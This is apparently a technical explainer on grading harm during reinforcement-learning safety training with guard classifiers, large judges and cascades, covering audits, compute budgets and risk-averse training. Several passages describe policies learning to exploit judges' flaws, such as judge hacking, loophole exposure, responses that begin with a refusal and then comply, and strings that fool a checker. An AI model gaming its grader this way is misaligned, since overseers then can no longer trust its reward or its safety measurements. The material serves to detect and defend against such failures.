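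*CorrectGuard* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that predict a guardrail's errors. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best-calibrated combination's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but the models still ranked the doubtful cases well. This favors escalating the most doubtful 10% of each batch over escalating everything above a fixed score. Escalating a fixed share also keeps the number of judge calls steady when scores drift.

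### What training does to the misses

If the cheap grader confidently rates a harmful response as safe during training, the response earns a high reward, and the update can make similar responses more likely. The grader and its threshold stay the same while the policy's responses change, so an error rate measured at the start may soon be wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on school mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are correct. The reward was a judge's estimate that the answer was right, made without the key. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, and then left it unchanged. These are the results for a 0.5B policy:

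| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at the start | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The larger judges degraded less, but all three accepted far more wrong answers by the end. Many of these were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. This small policy didn't measurably improve with the answer key as its reward either, so the judge isn't the only reason its accuracy failed to rise. A 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points with the answer key but showed no clear gain with any of the judges.

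A more capable policy may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o-mini check mathematics solutions by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14B model's.

Which of a judge's flaws a policy exploits depends on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5B policy on mathematics with several judges, after fine-tuning it to produce 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer now and then. Before training, they calculated each kind's *exposure*:

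exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only 6. The policy did not exploit any flaw in these runs whose exposure was below 1.92 accepted responses per step. Without the fine-tuning, the policy produced responses that triggered these flaws so rarely that it exploited none of them in 300 steps.

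Exploitation also occurred only on hard prompts, where the judge rejected most of the group, so an accepted response got a large advantage. In harm grading, a harmful response that the guard misses gets an advantage of +2.65 if the guard catches the other seven in its group, but zero if the other seven are safe and have the same score. Misses therefore do the most damage on prompts that the policy usually answers harmfully.

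The evidence on harm itself is more mixed. During their training runs, Lee and colleagues counted confident misses as a share of all responses to harmful prompts, using Qwen3Guard to decide what was harmful. For two runs of each type on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Harm reward | Confident misses, first 50 steps | Confident misses, steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48%, 1.74% | 0.54%, 1.30% |
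| Jev's verdict, rounded to 0 or 1 | 2.41%, 2.00% | 3.93%, 3.74% |
| Cascade from Jev to GPT-4o-mini | 1.58%, 1.65% | 2.59%, 2.27% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, confident misses fell in all 11 of the team's runs on the two policies, and in seven runs they fell by more than chance would explain. They usually fell more slowly than other harm. In the first Llama run, the share of responses that were harmful fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, while confident misses rose from 14% to 18% of harmful responses. A team that tracks only the second share could think that training had failed, even though confident misses had become rarer.

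With the rounded verdict, confident misses rose significantly in both runs, which is a clearer warning. The policy still resisted more HarmBench attacks than before training, so the run would have looked successful on a benchmark alone. The rises with the cascade could be due to chance, and on Qwen2.5-7B its confident misses fell slightly.

When WildGuard supplied the reward, the result depended on which outside grader was used. The rate of confident misses stayed flat when measured with Qwen3Guard, but in one of the two runs it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% when measured with gpt-oss-120b. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

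### Auditing what the guard passes

The way to find confident misses is to have the judge grade some rollouts that the cascade would not normally send it:

1. Select each unescalated rollout with the same small probability, such as 2%, whatever its score. These rollouts are the *audit sample*.
2. Send them to the judge and count the ones it finds harmful.
3. Divide that number by the size of the audit sample to estimate the missed-harm rate.
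4. If the rate rises above a limit set in advance, change the threshold or retrain the guard.

A random audit has an advantage over a benchmark of known attacks because it finds each kind of miss in proportion to its exposure, meaning how often the policy produces that kind of harm and the guard passes it.

Suppose that the harm rate in the example run has fallen to 1% and that the first stage escalates 85% of harmful rollouts. Each step then has about 10 harmful rollouts, and about 1.5 of them are among the roughly 920 rollouts that aren't escalated. A 2% audit of those 920 covers about 18 and finds an average of 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 misses per step, or one in about 33 steps. Over 300 steps, it would find about 9 of 460 misses. At Claude Fable 5.2's $0.056 per call, these audits would cost about $310.

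It is therefore normal for audits to find no misses for a long period, and this doesn't show that the guard is working. If the true missed-harm rate is p, n independent audits find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n audits find no misses, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 33 steps, or about 600 audits, with no misses found, the upper limit is 0.5%. That still allows up to 4.6 misses per step, three times the true number.

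One possible rule is to act after four or more misses in 50 steps. With the numbers above, chance alone would trigger it in about 7% of 50-step periods. If the number of misses tripled, it would trigger about two-thirds of the time. Smaller changes take far more audits to detect. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies classifiers that abstain when unsure, 2,000 probes had only an 11.3% chance of detecting a 2.5% shift in which the inputs looked the same but their correct labels changed.

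A large audit at each checkpoint gives a faster answer. Sending the judge every unescalated rollout from two consecutive steps would take about 1,840 calls, cost $103, and find about three misses. Neither kind of audit has to slow training, because the update doesn't depend on the results.

The audit can also sample some score ranges more heavily than others. In the invented sample used earlier to choose thresholds, the guard missed 4 harmful rollouts among 1,500 with scores below 0.02 and another 4 among 250 with scores from 0.02 to 0.10. Auditing 1.7% of the first range and 4% of the second takes about as many calls as auditing 2% of both, but finds about 40% more misses. The lowest scores still need some audits because they include the misses where the guard was most confident.

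When the missed-harm rate rises, changing the threshold is quicker than retraining the guard, and it works if the new misses scored just outside the range that goes to the judge. If they scored close to zero, the guard needs retraining. Nine misses are too few to retrain on, but a developer can use them to search the stored rollouts for similar text and label what turns up. Retraining changes what the guard's scores mean, so the developer also has to choose the thresholds again.

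### Weighting the audited grades

If the audit samples some rollouts more heavily than others, a plain average of the results is biased. Weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability corrects this. A rollout selected with probability 2% counts as 50 rollouts, and one selected with probability 4% counts as 25.

Lee and colleagues' human audit included 98 responses that Jev and Qwen3Guard had both classified as safe. Of these, 15 were refusals and 83 were substantive answers, whereas 94.5% of such responses in the training run were refusals. In their final labels, the annotators judged two of the 98 (2%) harmful. Weighting the sample to match the proportions in the training run lowered the estimated harmful share to 0.1%.

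The same method can put audited grades into the reward. Let g be the reward from the guard, j the reward from the judge, and π the probability of an audit. Set a to 1 if the rollout is audited and 0 if it isn't. The corrected reward is

g + (a/π) × (j − g)

For a confident miss with g = 0.99, j = 0 and π = 0.02, the reward is

- 0.99 without an audit, which happens 98% of the time
- 0.99 − 50 × 0.99 = −48.51 with an audit, which happens 2% of the time

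The average reward is 0.98 × 0.99 − 0.02 × 48.51 = 0, which is the judge's grade. The correction removes the guard's bias, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of 6.9 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

With RLOO, if this rollout were in a group with seven safe ones that each had a reward of 0.99, its advantage would be −49.5 and each of the others would get +7.1. Advantages are normally between −1 and 1, so this one audit would dominate the update, and the policy would have changed many times before the next audit balanced it. With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −2.65 and +0.38 whether the weight is 50 or 1. This makes the update less extreme, but the weighting no longer removes the bias.

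Auditing 10% of rollouts instead of 2% lowers the weight from 50 to 10 but takes five times as many calls. Keeping the 2% audit and capping the weight at 5 also reduces the noise, but removes only a tenth of the bias. Random audits therefore seem more useful for measuring misses than for correcting the reward.

A simulation by Rajput and colleagues also supports this. They repeatedly retrained a simple classifier on corrections from an imperfect verifier, and its final error was 25%. Auditing 40% of items at random and training on the results lowered the error only to 22%, because most audits covered items the verifier could already grade correctly. Using four verifiers with different blind spots lowered it to 14%, but required four verifier calls per item.

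### Signs of trouble in the logs

Audits find few misses, so it helps to watch for other signs that the guard is failing. Each can also have a harmless cause:

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The escalation rate falls | The policy writes less harmful or borderline text | See whether audits find fewer misses too |
| The guard and the judge disagree more often at the same guard score | The mix of prompts has changed | Compare the same types of prompt |
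| The reward rises, but an outside grader sees no gain | The outside grader applies different rules | Have people label a sample of recent rollouts |

The first is the easiest to misread, because a falling escalation rate also lowers the bill. The second needs fresh rollouts, because a frozen guard always gives old ones the same scores. A fixed set of old rollouts can still show whether the judge has changed, for instance after a provider update. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues regraded 4,324 test items for $0.14 and found that the two versions agreed on 98–99% of them.

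The third sign is the most informative, because it doesn't rely on the cascade's own graders. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 7B model on corrected versions of the mathematics answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. The error rate of the cascade's final answers stayed near 3% when judged by GPT-4o-mini, but ranged from 14% to 32% when checked against the answer key. This was a single run, and it used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but the gap is too large to be noise.

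### The judge can be wrong too

The audit calculations so far are for a judge that makes no errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless rollouts, the 18 audits per step would yield an average of 0.18 false alarms and 0.03 real misses, so six of every seven apparent misses would be harmless. Over 300 steps, there would be about 55 false alarms and 9 real misses, few enough for a person to read them all. But if the audited grades went into the reward with a weight of 50, most of the resulting large penalties would fall on harmless rollouts.

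Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the judge's false-positive rate is known precisely. In this example, the judge would flag about 1.2% of the audit sample, and subtracting 1% leaves the true rate of about 0.17%. If the judge's false-positive rate were actually 0.9% or 1.1%, the estimate would be off by about 0.1 percentage points, more than half of the true rate.

Lee and colleagues' human audit found a similar excess of false alarms. Two annotators labeled 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 8 (13%) were harmful according to the final labels. Automated graders' estimates of confident misses were seven to nine times too high.

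The judge can also repeat the guard's mistakes. The annotators' labels, together with the two responses that both graders had called safe, gave 10 confident misses. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. An audit that relied on any of these judges would have reported almost no missed harm, so people should also label a random sample of the rollouts that both the guard and the judge pass.

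Even the human labels are uncertain here. The two annotators worked from the same guidelines but agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and none of the 10 responses got a harmful label from both. Some of these apparent misses may therefore be cases that the safety rules don't settle.

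## Dividing a fixed budget between rollouts and grading

Every grading call uses compute that could have gone to more rollouts. With all costs per rollout,

budget = rollouts × (generation + update + grading)

In the example run, the 8B policy uses about 16 TFLOP to read a prompt and write a response. Training on those 1,000 tokens takes about three times as much, 48 TFLOP, because the program also has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. That makes 64 TFLOP before any grading. With the 8B guard as the grader, 300 steps use about 29 million TFLOP, and the same budget pays for:

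| Grader | TFLOP per rollout | Rollouts | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B guard | 96 | 307,200 | 300 |
| Cascade, 10% escalated | 118 | 249,500 | 244 |
| Large judge | 286 | 103,100 | 101 |

The judge's grades therefore have to be about three times as useful as the guard's to justify their cost.

The equation gives the number of rollouts a budget allows, but the number needed to train a policy also depends on the quality of the grades. Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a target quality. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 are reported to reduce both the resources used to run rollouts and the amount of rollout work needed for learning.

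### What a noisy grade is worth

Suppose the harm rate p rises by a small amount d. A perfect grader's flags rise by d as well, and each grade has variance p(1 − p). A grader with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f flags a share

q = f + p(s − f)

of all rollouts. Its flags rise by only (s − f)d, and each grade has variance q(1 − q). The number of grades needed to detect a difference grows with the variance and shrinks with the square of the difference. N noisy grades are therefore worth about

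N × (s − f)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

perfect ones.

The same fraction follows from the theory of GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 0-or-1 grades and large groups, the average advantages of good and bad responses differ by (s − f) / √(q(1 − q)). Dividing this difference by the difference for a perfect grader and squaring the result gives the fraction.

Suppose the 8B guard has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the judge makes no mistakes. At a harm rate of 30%, the guard flags 26.9% of rollouts, and each guard grade gives 0.74 times as much information as a judge grade. Since a graded rollout takes a third as much compute with the guard, the guard gives about 2.2 times as much information per unit of compute. At a harm rate of 1%, a guard grade gives only 0.25 times as much information as a judge grade, because most of the guard's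 flags are false alarms. The guard then gives 0.74 times as much information per unit of compute as the judge, so the judge is the better choice.

A cascade does better at low harm rates. Suppose it escalates 10% of rollouts, including everything the guard flags, and the extra escalations happen to catch no further harm. The judge removes all the false alarms, and the sensitivity stays at 85%. Relative to using the judge alone, the information per unit of compute is:

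| Harm rate | Guard alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6.25% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 2.1 |

In the first row, the guard flags 27% of rollouts, and the cascade has to escalate all of them to the judge. With these error rates, the guard alone is the best choice when the harm rate is above about 10%, and the cascade is better below that. A run could therefore start with the guard alone and add the judge once the harm rate falls below this threshold.

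When harm is rare, reducing false positives helps more than catching the remaining harm. At a harm rate of 1%, lowering the guard's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5% raises the value of its grades from 0.25 to 0.53. Raising its sensitivity from 85% to 100% raises the value only to 0.33. This comparison is about how fast the policy learns from the average grade, not how serious a missed harmful response is.

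### How far to trust these figures

The comparison at 1% depends heavily on its assumptions. If the judge had a sensitivity of 95% and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless rollouts, each of its grades would give 0.46 times as much information as a perfect grade. The guard would then give 1.6 times as much information per unit of compute as the judge.

Counting operations also understates the GPU time the judge needs, because writing is slow. Suppose a GPU performs 500 trillion operations per second when reading or training, and 50 trillion when writing.

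| | GPU-seconds per rollout, with generation and update | Information per GPU-second at a 1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B guard | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Cascade | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Large judge | 2.11 | 1.0 |

The guard now outperforms the judge even at a harm rate of 1%, and the cascade's advantage over the judge grows. The two speeds are invented, so a developer would need to redo the calculation with GPU-seconds measured on their own run.

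Squaring the gap between advantages assumes that sampling noise limits training. In very large groups, this noise hardly matters, and learning speed depends on the unsquared gap. At a harm rate of 1%, the guard's gap is half of a perfect grader's, so the policy would learn half as fast per step with a third of the compute. With only about ten harmful rollouts per step, sampling noise probably matters a great deal, so the squared gap seems more accurate.

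The most doubtful assumption is that errors depend only on whether a rollout is harmful. The confident misses described earlier cluster on particular kinds of text, and more grades from the same guard don't average them out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic answer checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. The formula is therefore best for comparing graders that make similar kinds of error.

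### What happens when the grades are noisy

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs, using deliberately corrupted grades. The policy improved when s − f was positive and got worse when it was negative. In their model, as long as s − f stays positive, noise changes how long training takes but not its final result.

That is less reassuring on a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi report that clean grades gave a final score of 20.8. In the noisiest runs that still learned, where s − f was 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones. The formula also predicts this order, because errors on the more common class do more damage and most of the policy's programs were wrong. In a harm run with few harmful responses, it predicts more damage from errors on harmless responses.

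The theory also predicts that false alarms slow the final stage of training most. The harm rate on a prompt eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps if the grader never flags a harmless response, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps if it sometimes does. With false alarms, reducing harm a hundredfold late in training would take about 100 times as many steps instead of 10. Rad and colleagues derive this for a simplified policy that chooses among a few types of answer, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a language model.

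In other experiments, the effect varied greatly between policies. When one team reversed the grades on 40% of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct grades. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although its s − f of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. In another study, reversing every grade in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual grades lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A guard that grades each response separately is likely to make errors on individual grades rather than whole groups.

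The evidence on whether to spend more compute on a better grader is also mixed. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the best reward was 0.704 for a policy trained with a 4B grader and 0.871 for one trained with a 30B grader. But a checker that classified answers far more accurately than the standard rule-based one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Selective checking was more efficient. Calling a 1.5B model only when a fixed rule rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step 6% longer.

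Studies that use random grading errors may make real graders look better than they are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that these studies average over tasks. It instead measures, before training, which tasks a flawed set of program tests grades incorrectly. A team grading for harm could similarly calculate s and f for each category of harm. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical, so none of these figures is a forecast for a harm reward.

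### Training on the worst outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so many harmless responses can outweigh a few very harmful ones. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over only the worst share of outcomes, and the size of that share is the risk level, α. If 98 of 100 responses have a reward of 1, one has 0.5 and one has 0, the average is 0.985, while the CVaR at α = 2% is 0.25.

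Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, optimize this with a simple change to the training loop:

1. In the first steps, train on the whole batch, so that the policy also learns from good responses.
2. Gradually drop the responses with the highest rewards.
3. For the rest of the run, train only on the worst share α of each batch.

This raised the non-toxicity score on the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from 2.56 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 2.83, with GPT-2 as the policy and a small toxicity classifier as the grader. The settings compared used α between 20% and 40%, which is far from the case of rare harm.

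The policy still has to write every response and the grader has to read it, even if the update uses only a few. With the 8B guard, the cost per response that reaches the update is

(16 + 32) / α + 48 TFLOP

This is 208 TFLOP at α = 30% and about 4,850 TFLOP at α = 1%. With the large judge, the α = 1% figure rises to about 23,850 TFLOP.

The worst 1% of the example's 1,024 rollouts is only ten samples. At a harm rate of 1%, almost all ten would be harmful if the grader were perfect. The guard flags about 9 harmful responses and 20 harmless ones, so if it gives only yes-or-no labels, ten flagged responses will include about three harmful ones on average. An update on those ten would mostly punish harmless text. The cascade would fix most of this, because the judge can find the nine harmful responses by grading only the flagged ones.

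Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, explain why grading errors matter more for CVaR than for an average. CVaR can give a response in the tail up to 1/α times its normal weight, and an error in that response's grade gets the same extra weight. In their upper bound on the total loss from learning, the part from ordinary sampling grows with 1/√α and the part from corrupted labels grows with 1/α, so going from α = 100% to 1% multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 100. Their model has linear rewards and learns from comparisons, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a language model.

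Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose it after training. A small network learns the reward below which a response counts as part of the tail, which avoids having to estimate the cutoff from each batch. They trained at five levels of α from 10% to 90%, mostly on a very small policy, Pythia-70M, with a 7B model grading harm. Policies trained in the older way, each at a single level of α, show what the choice of α does:

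| Trained at | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| α = 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Higher scores are safer. On this task, concentrating on the worst responses improved the tail without making the other responses less safe. On the task of writing positive film reviews, there was a trade-off, and training at α = 10% lowered the average over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α for a real application, and they didn't train at 1%, where the shortage of samples would be most severe.

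A related approach constrains the whole distribution of harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes a method that lets the developer weight some parts of the distribution more heavily than others. It produced responses that were less harmful than those from a standard method that limits only average harm, with competitive helpfulness. Weighting may use the available samples better than a strict cutoff, but it can't compensate for harmful responses missing from those samples.

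### Producing rare harm on purpose

At a harm rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight rollouts contain a harmful one, or about ten of the 128 groups in a step. This assumes harm is spread evenly over the prompts. If it is concentrated on a few, even fewer groups contain a harmful rollout. Groups without one produce no update, even with a perfect grader.

The guard's false alarms make this worse. In about 14% of all groups, every response is harmless but the guard flags at least one. That is twice the share of groups in which it catches real harm, so most of the updates in such a step would come from mistakes.

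*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to write low-reward responses that the policy might plausibly produce. RePULSe then lowers the policy's probability of writing these responses, giving the most weight to the worst. The policy also goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on its own responses.

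The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2 with one prompt and two-token outputs, so the exact probability of a swear word could be calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly, but then reduced it little further because the policy rarely sampled swear words any more. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling without reducing the average reward.

RePULSe uses two sets of responses per step, so with the same total number of samples as the other methods, it made half as many updates. It still had a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs on policies of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. But the same reward model was used to train the policy and to identify bad outputs, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model. The responses were also at most 100 tokens long. The result depends on the policy being close to the end of its training,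 because methods with twice as many updates did better when the policy still had a lot of room to improve.

A harm team would also have to grade the second model's responses, which doubles the number of grading calls. The extra calls are easier to justify late in a run, when the grader finds no harm in most of the policy's own responses. The second model is trained to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

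### Choosing the group size

Sampling more responses per prompt makes each group more likely to contain both good and bad responses. In *Each Prompt Matters*, it lowered the share of groups with identical rewards by 17%, and the Shopee team chose the group size at which the gain no longer justified the extra compute.

If the total number of rollouts is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. In the example, with 1,024 rollouts and a 1% harm rate:

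| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Groups with harm | Number of such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 7.7% | 9.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 27.5% | 8.8 |

Both designs produce about ten harmful responses, so larger groups don't find more harm, but they do increase the effect of each flag in GRPO. A lone flagged response in a group of 32 gets an advantage of −5.57, about twice the magnitude it would get in a group of eight, whether or not the flag is correct. Large groups therefore need a grader with few false alarms.

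With the large judge, by contrast, the budget for one guard-graded step covers only 344 rollouts. The developer can keep groups of eight and use 43 prompts, or keep 86 prompts and use groups of four. At a 30% harm rate, 75% of groups of four contain both safe and harmful responses, compared with 94% of groups of eight. Cutting the number of prompts therefore seems better in this example, unless the run needs to cover many kinds of harm in every step.

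### Avoiding groups that teach nothing

If a group's scores are all equal, the program can skip the update, which saves 48 TFLOP per rollout. A run that also penalizes the policy for drifting from its original version still needs an update for that penalty. At a harm rate of 1%, skipping these updates would lower the average compute per rollout by about 37% with the cascade, from 118 to about 74 TFLOP, but by only about 15% with the judge, from 286 to 242.

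Some programs go further and use *dynamic sampling*, which replaces uniform groups with new ones until the batch is full. At a 1% harm rate, this would discard about 12 groups for each one kept. Each discarded group of eight wastes about 1,900 TFLOP of generation and grading with the judge, or 384 with the guard. The Shopee team rejected this approach for its very large model because rollouts were too valuable to discard.

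Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared dynamic sampling with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems. Each method had the same budget of generated tokens, including those in discarded responses. Dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points below ordinary GRPO.

Choosing prompts before generating anything worked better. At each step, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts and used the policy's hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict how often the policy would succeed. They trained on the six prompts with predicted success rates closest to 50%, plus two random ones. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Qwen3Guard's filter chose prompts once before training, whereas this one adapts as the policy changes.

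The method may help less with harm. It gave a significant gain in four of the five settings where the policy was likely to fail on more than half of the candidate prompts, and in none of the seven others. Late in a harm run, the policy answers most prompts safely, so the run resembles those seven. But even the easiest prompt set in the study had a predicted success rate of 79%, so the results don't cover a policy that succeeds 99% of the time and hardly ever produces a useful group.

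A lower-compute version used only the result of each prompt's previous group, with no extra pass through the model, and gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A harm run could likewise sample a prompt less often after its last group was entirely safe. It should still return to such prompts occasionally, because the policy may get worse on them and eight safe responses don't rule out a harm rate of several percent.

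### Using the judge on some steps

Another way to limit the judge's compute is to have it grade every tenth training step and leave the rest to the guard. This takes an average of 115 TFLOP per rollout, almost the same as the cascade with 10% escalation. At a 1% harm rate, however, the average grade is worth 0.32 of a perfect one, compared with 0.85 for the cascade, because the judge spends most of its compute on harmless responses that the guard had already graded correctly.

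Grading whole steps lets the judge also grade the harmful rollouts that the guard confidently misses. The closest evidence comes from simple arithmetic tasks in a study that Gupta and Joshi review. The study's grader had a flaw that the policy could learn to exploit, and a fully reliable grader replaced it on some steps. Using the reliable grader every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing the worst collapses required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw. In the example, having the judge grade every second step would take 191 TFLOP per rollout and cut the run from 300 steps to about 150.

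A small number of reliable grades can also help correct the others. One method in the review sends about 10% of the answers that a fixed rule rejects to a small model, estimates how often the rule is wrong, and adjusts the update to compensate. This raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors were artificial, but the gain with real graders was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction also failed when the grading errors followed the policy's typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rate, so it is unlikely to fix a guard's systematic errors.

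### Training the guard on the judge's grades

A developer can also run the large judge once on a set of rollouts and fine-tune the guard to reproduce its grades, which is a form of *distillation*. Labeling 10,000 rollouts with the judge takes 2.2 million TFLOP, and one training pass of the 8B guard over them takes about 1 million. Together, these two steps use 11% of the example run's budget.

If this lowered the guard's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5%, the value of its grades at a 1% harm rate would roughly double. Even counting the compute used for distillation, the guard would then give about 1.4 times as much information per unit of compute as the judge, which is still less than the cascade's 2.1. Distillation is therefore most attractive when a rate limit or a high price per call makes it hard to use a judge throughout the run.

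A cascade produces such labels as a by-product. At 10% escalation, the judge grades about 102 rollouts per step, or roughly 30,700 over 300 steps. These are mostly rollouts that the guard flagged or scored as uncertain, and training the guard only on them may make it worse on ordinary text. The training set therefore also needs some of the random audits, with extra weight to make up for their small number.

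The guard also learns the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini caught none of Jev's confident misses in the human audit, so training a guard on its labels would not have corrected those misses. For such cases, money is better spent on human labels than on more labels from the judge.

Gupta and Joshi tested whether retraining a grader could fix particular errors. They took a language model that checked mathematics answers and fine-tuned it on short strings that had fooled it. During later GRPO runs, the average number of wrong answers it accepted fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that got between 9% and 31% of wrong answers accepted, so retraining a grader once before the run is unlikely to be enough.

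### Comparing graders at equal training time

A comparison after the same number of steps favors the more expensive grader, because it ignores the extra steps a cheaper one would have allowed. Singh and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They tested a *dense reward*, which gives separate credit to different parts of a solution. To estimate the credit, the program stopped each solution at five points and had the policy write four continuations from each. Compared with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward's accuracy differed by:

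| What the two runs had in common | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The continuations used 91% of the generated tokens, so ordinary GRPO made 584 updates while the dense reward made 50. Cutting the continuations from four to one at each point reduced the loss at equal training time to 2.2 points, which again suggests that a less precise grade that takes less compute can be a better use of a fixed budget.

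The last two rows differ because the program scores the continuations but doesn't train on them, so they take less GPU time than their number suggests. For a harm grader, counting generated tokens would instead miss almost all the compute, because a guard reads 2,000 tokens and writes only one. GPU-hours include both reading and writing, as long as they also cover the GPUs reserved for the grader. If the judge runs through a commercial API, the comparison should give each method the same total amount of money and report the elapsed time.

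Each method also needs its own learning rate. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO brought it to within half a point of the prompt-selection method described above. A team that tunes the learning rate for a new cascade but leaves the guard-only run at its default could easily credit the judge with a gain that came from the tuning.

Detecting small differences also takes many repeated runs. Singh and colleagues used 54 and 60 random seeds to establish gains of 1.7 and 0.8 points at equal tokens. Few teams have the compute to do that for a large policy, but one run per grader is too few to compare graders on harm. Lee and colleagues' two Llama runs differed widely even though both used the same Jev reward.

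A fair test for the example run would give the guard, the cascade and the judge the same number of GPU-hours, with a separately tuned learning rate and several seeds for each. An outside grader and a sample of human labels would measure harm and refusals at several points during training. The guard should do best while harm is common and the cascade once it is rare, so measuring only at the end could miss a change in their ranking.
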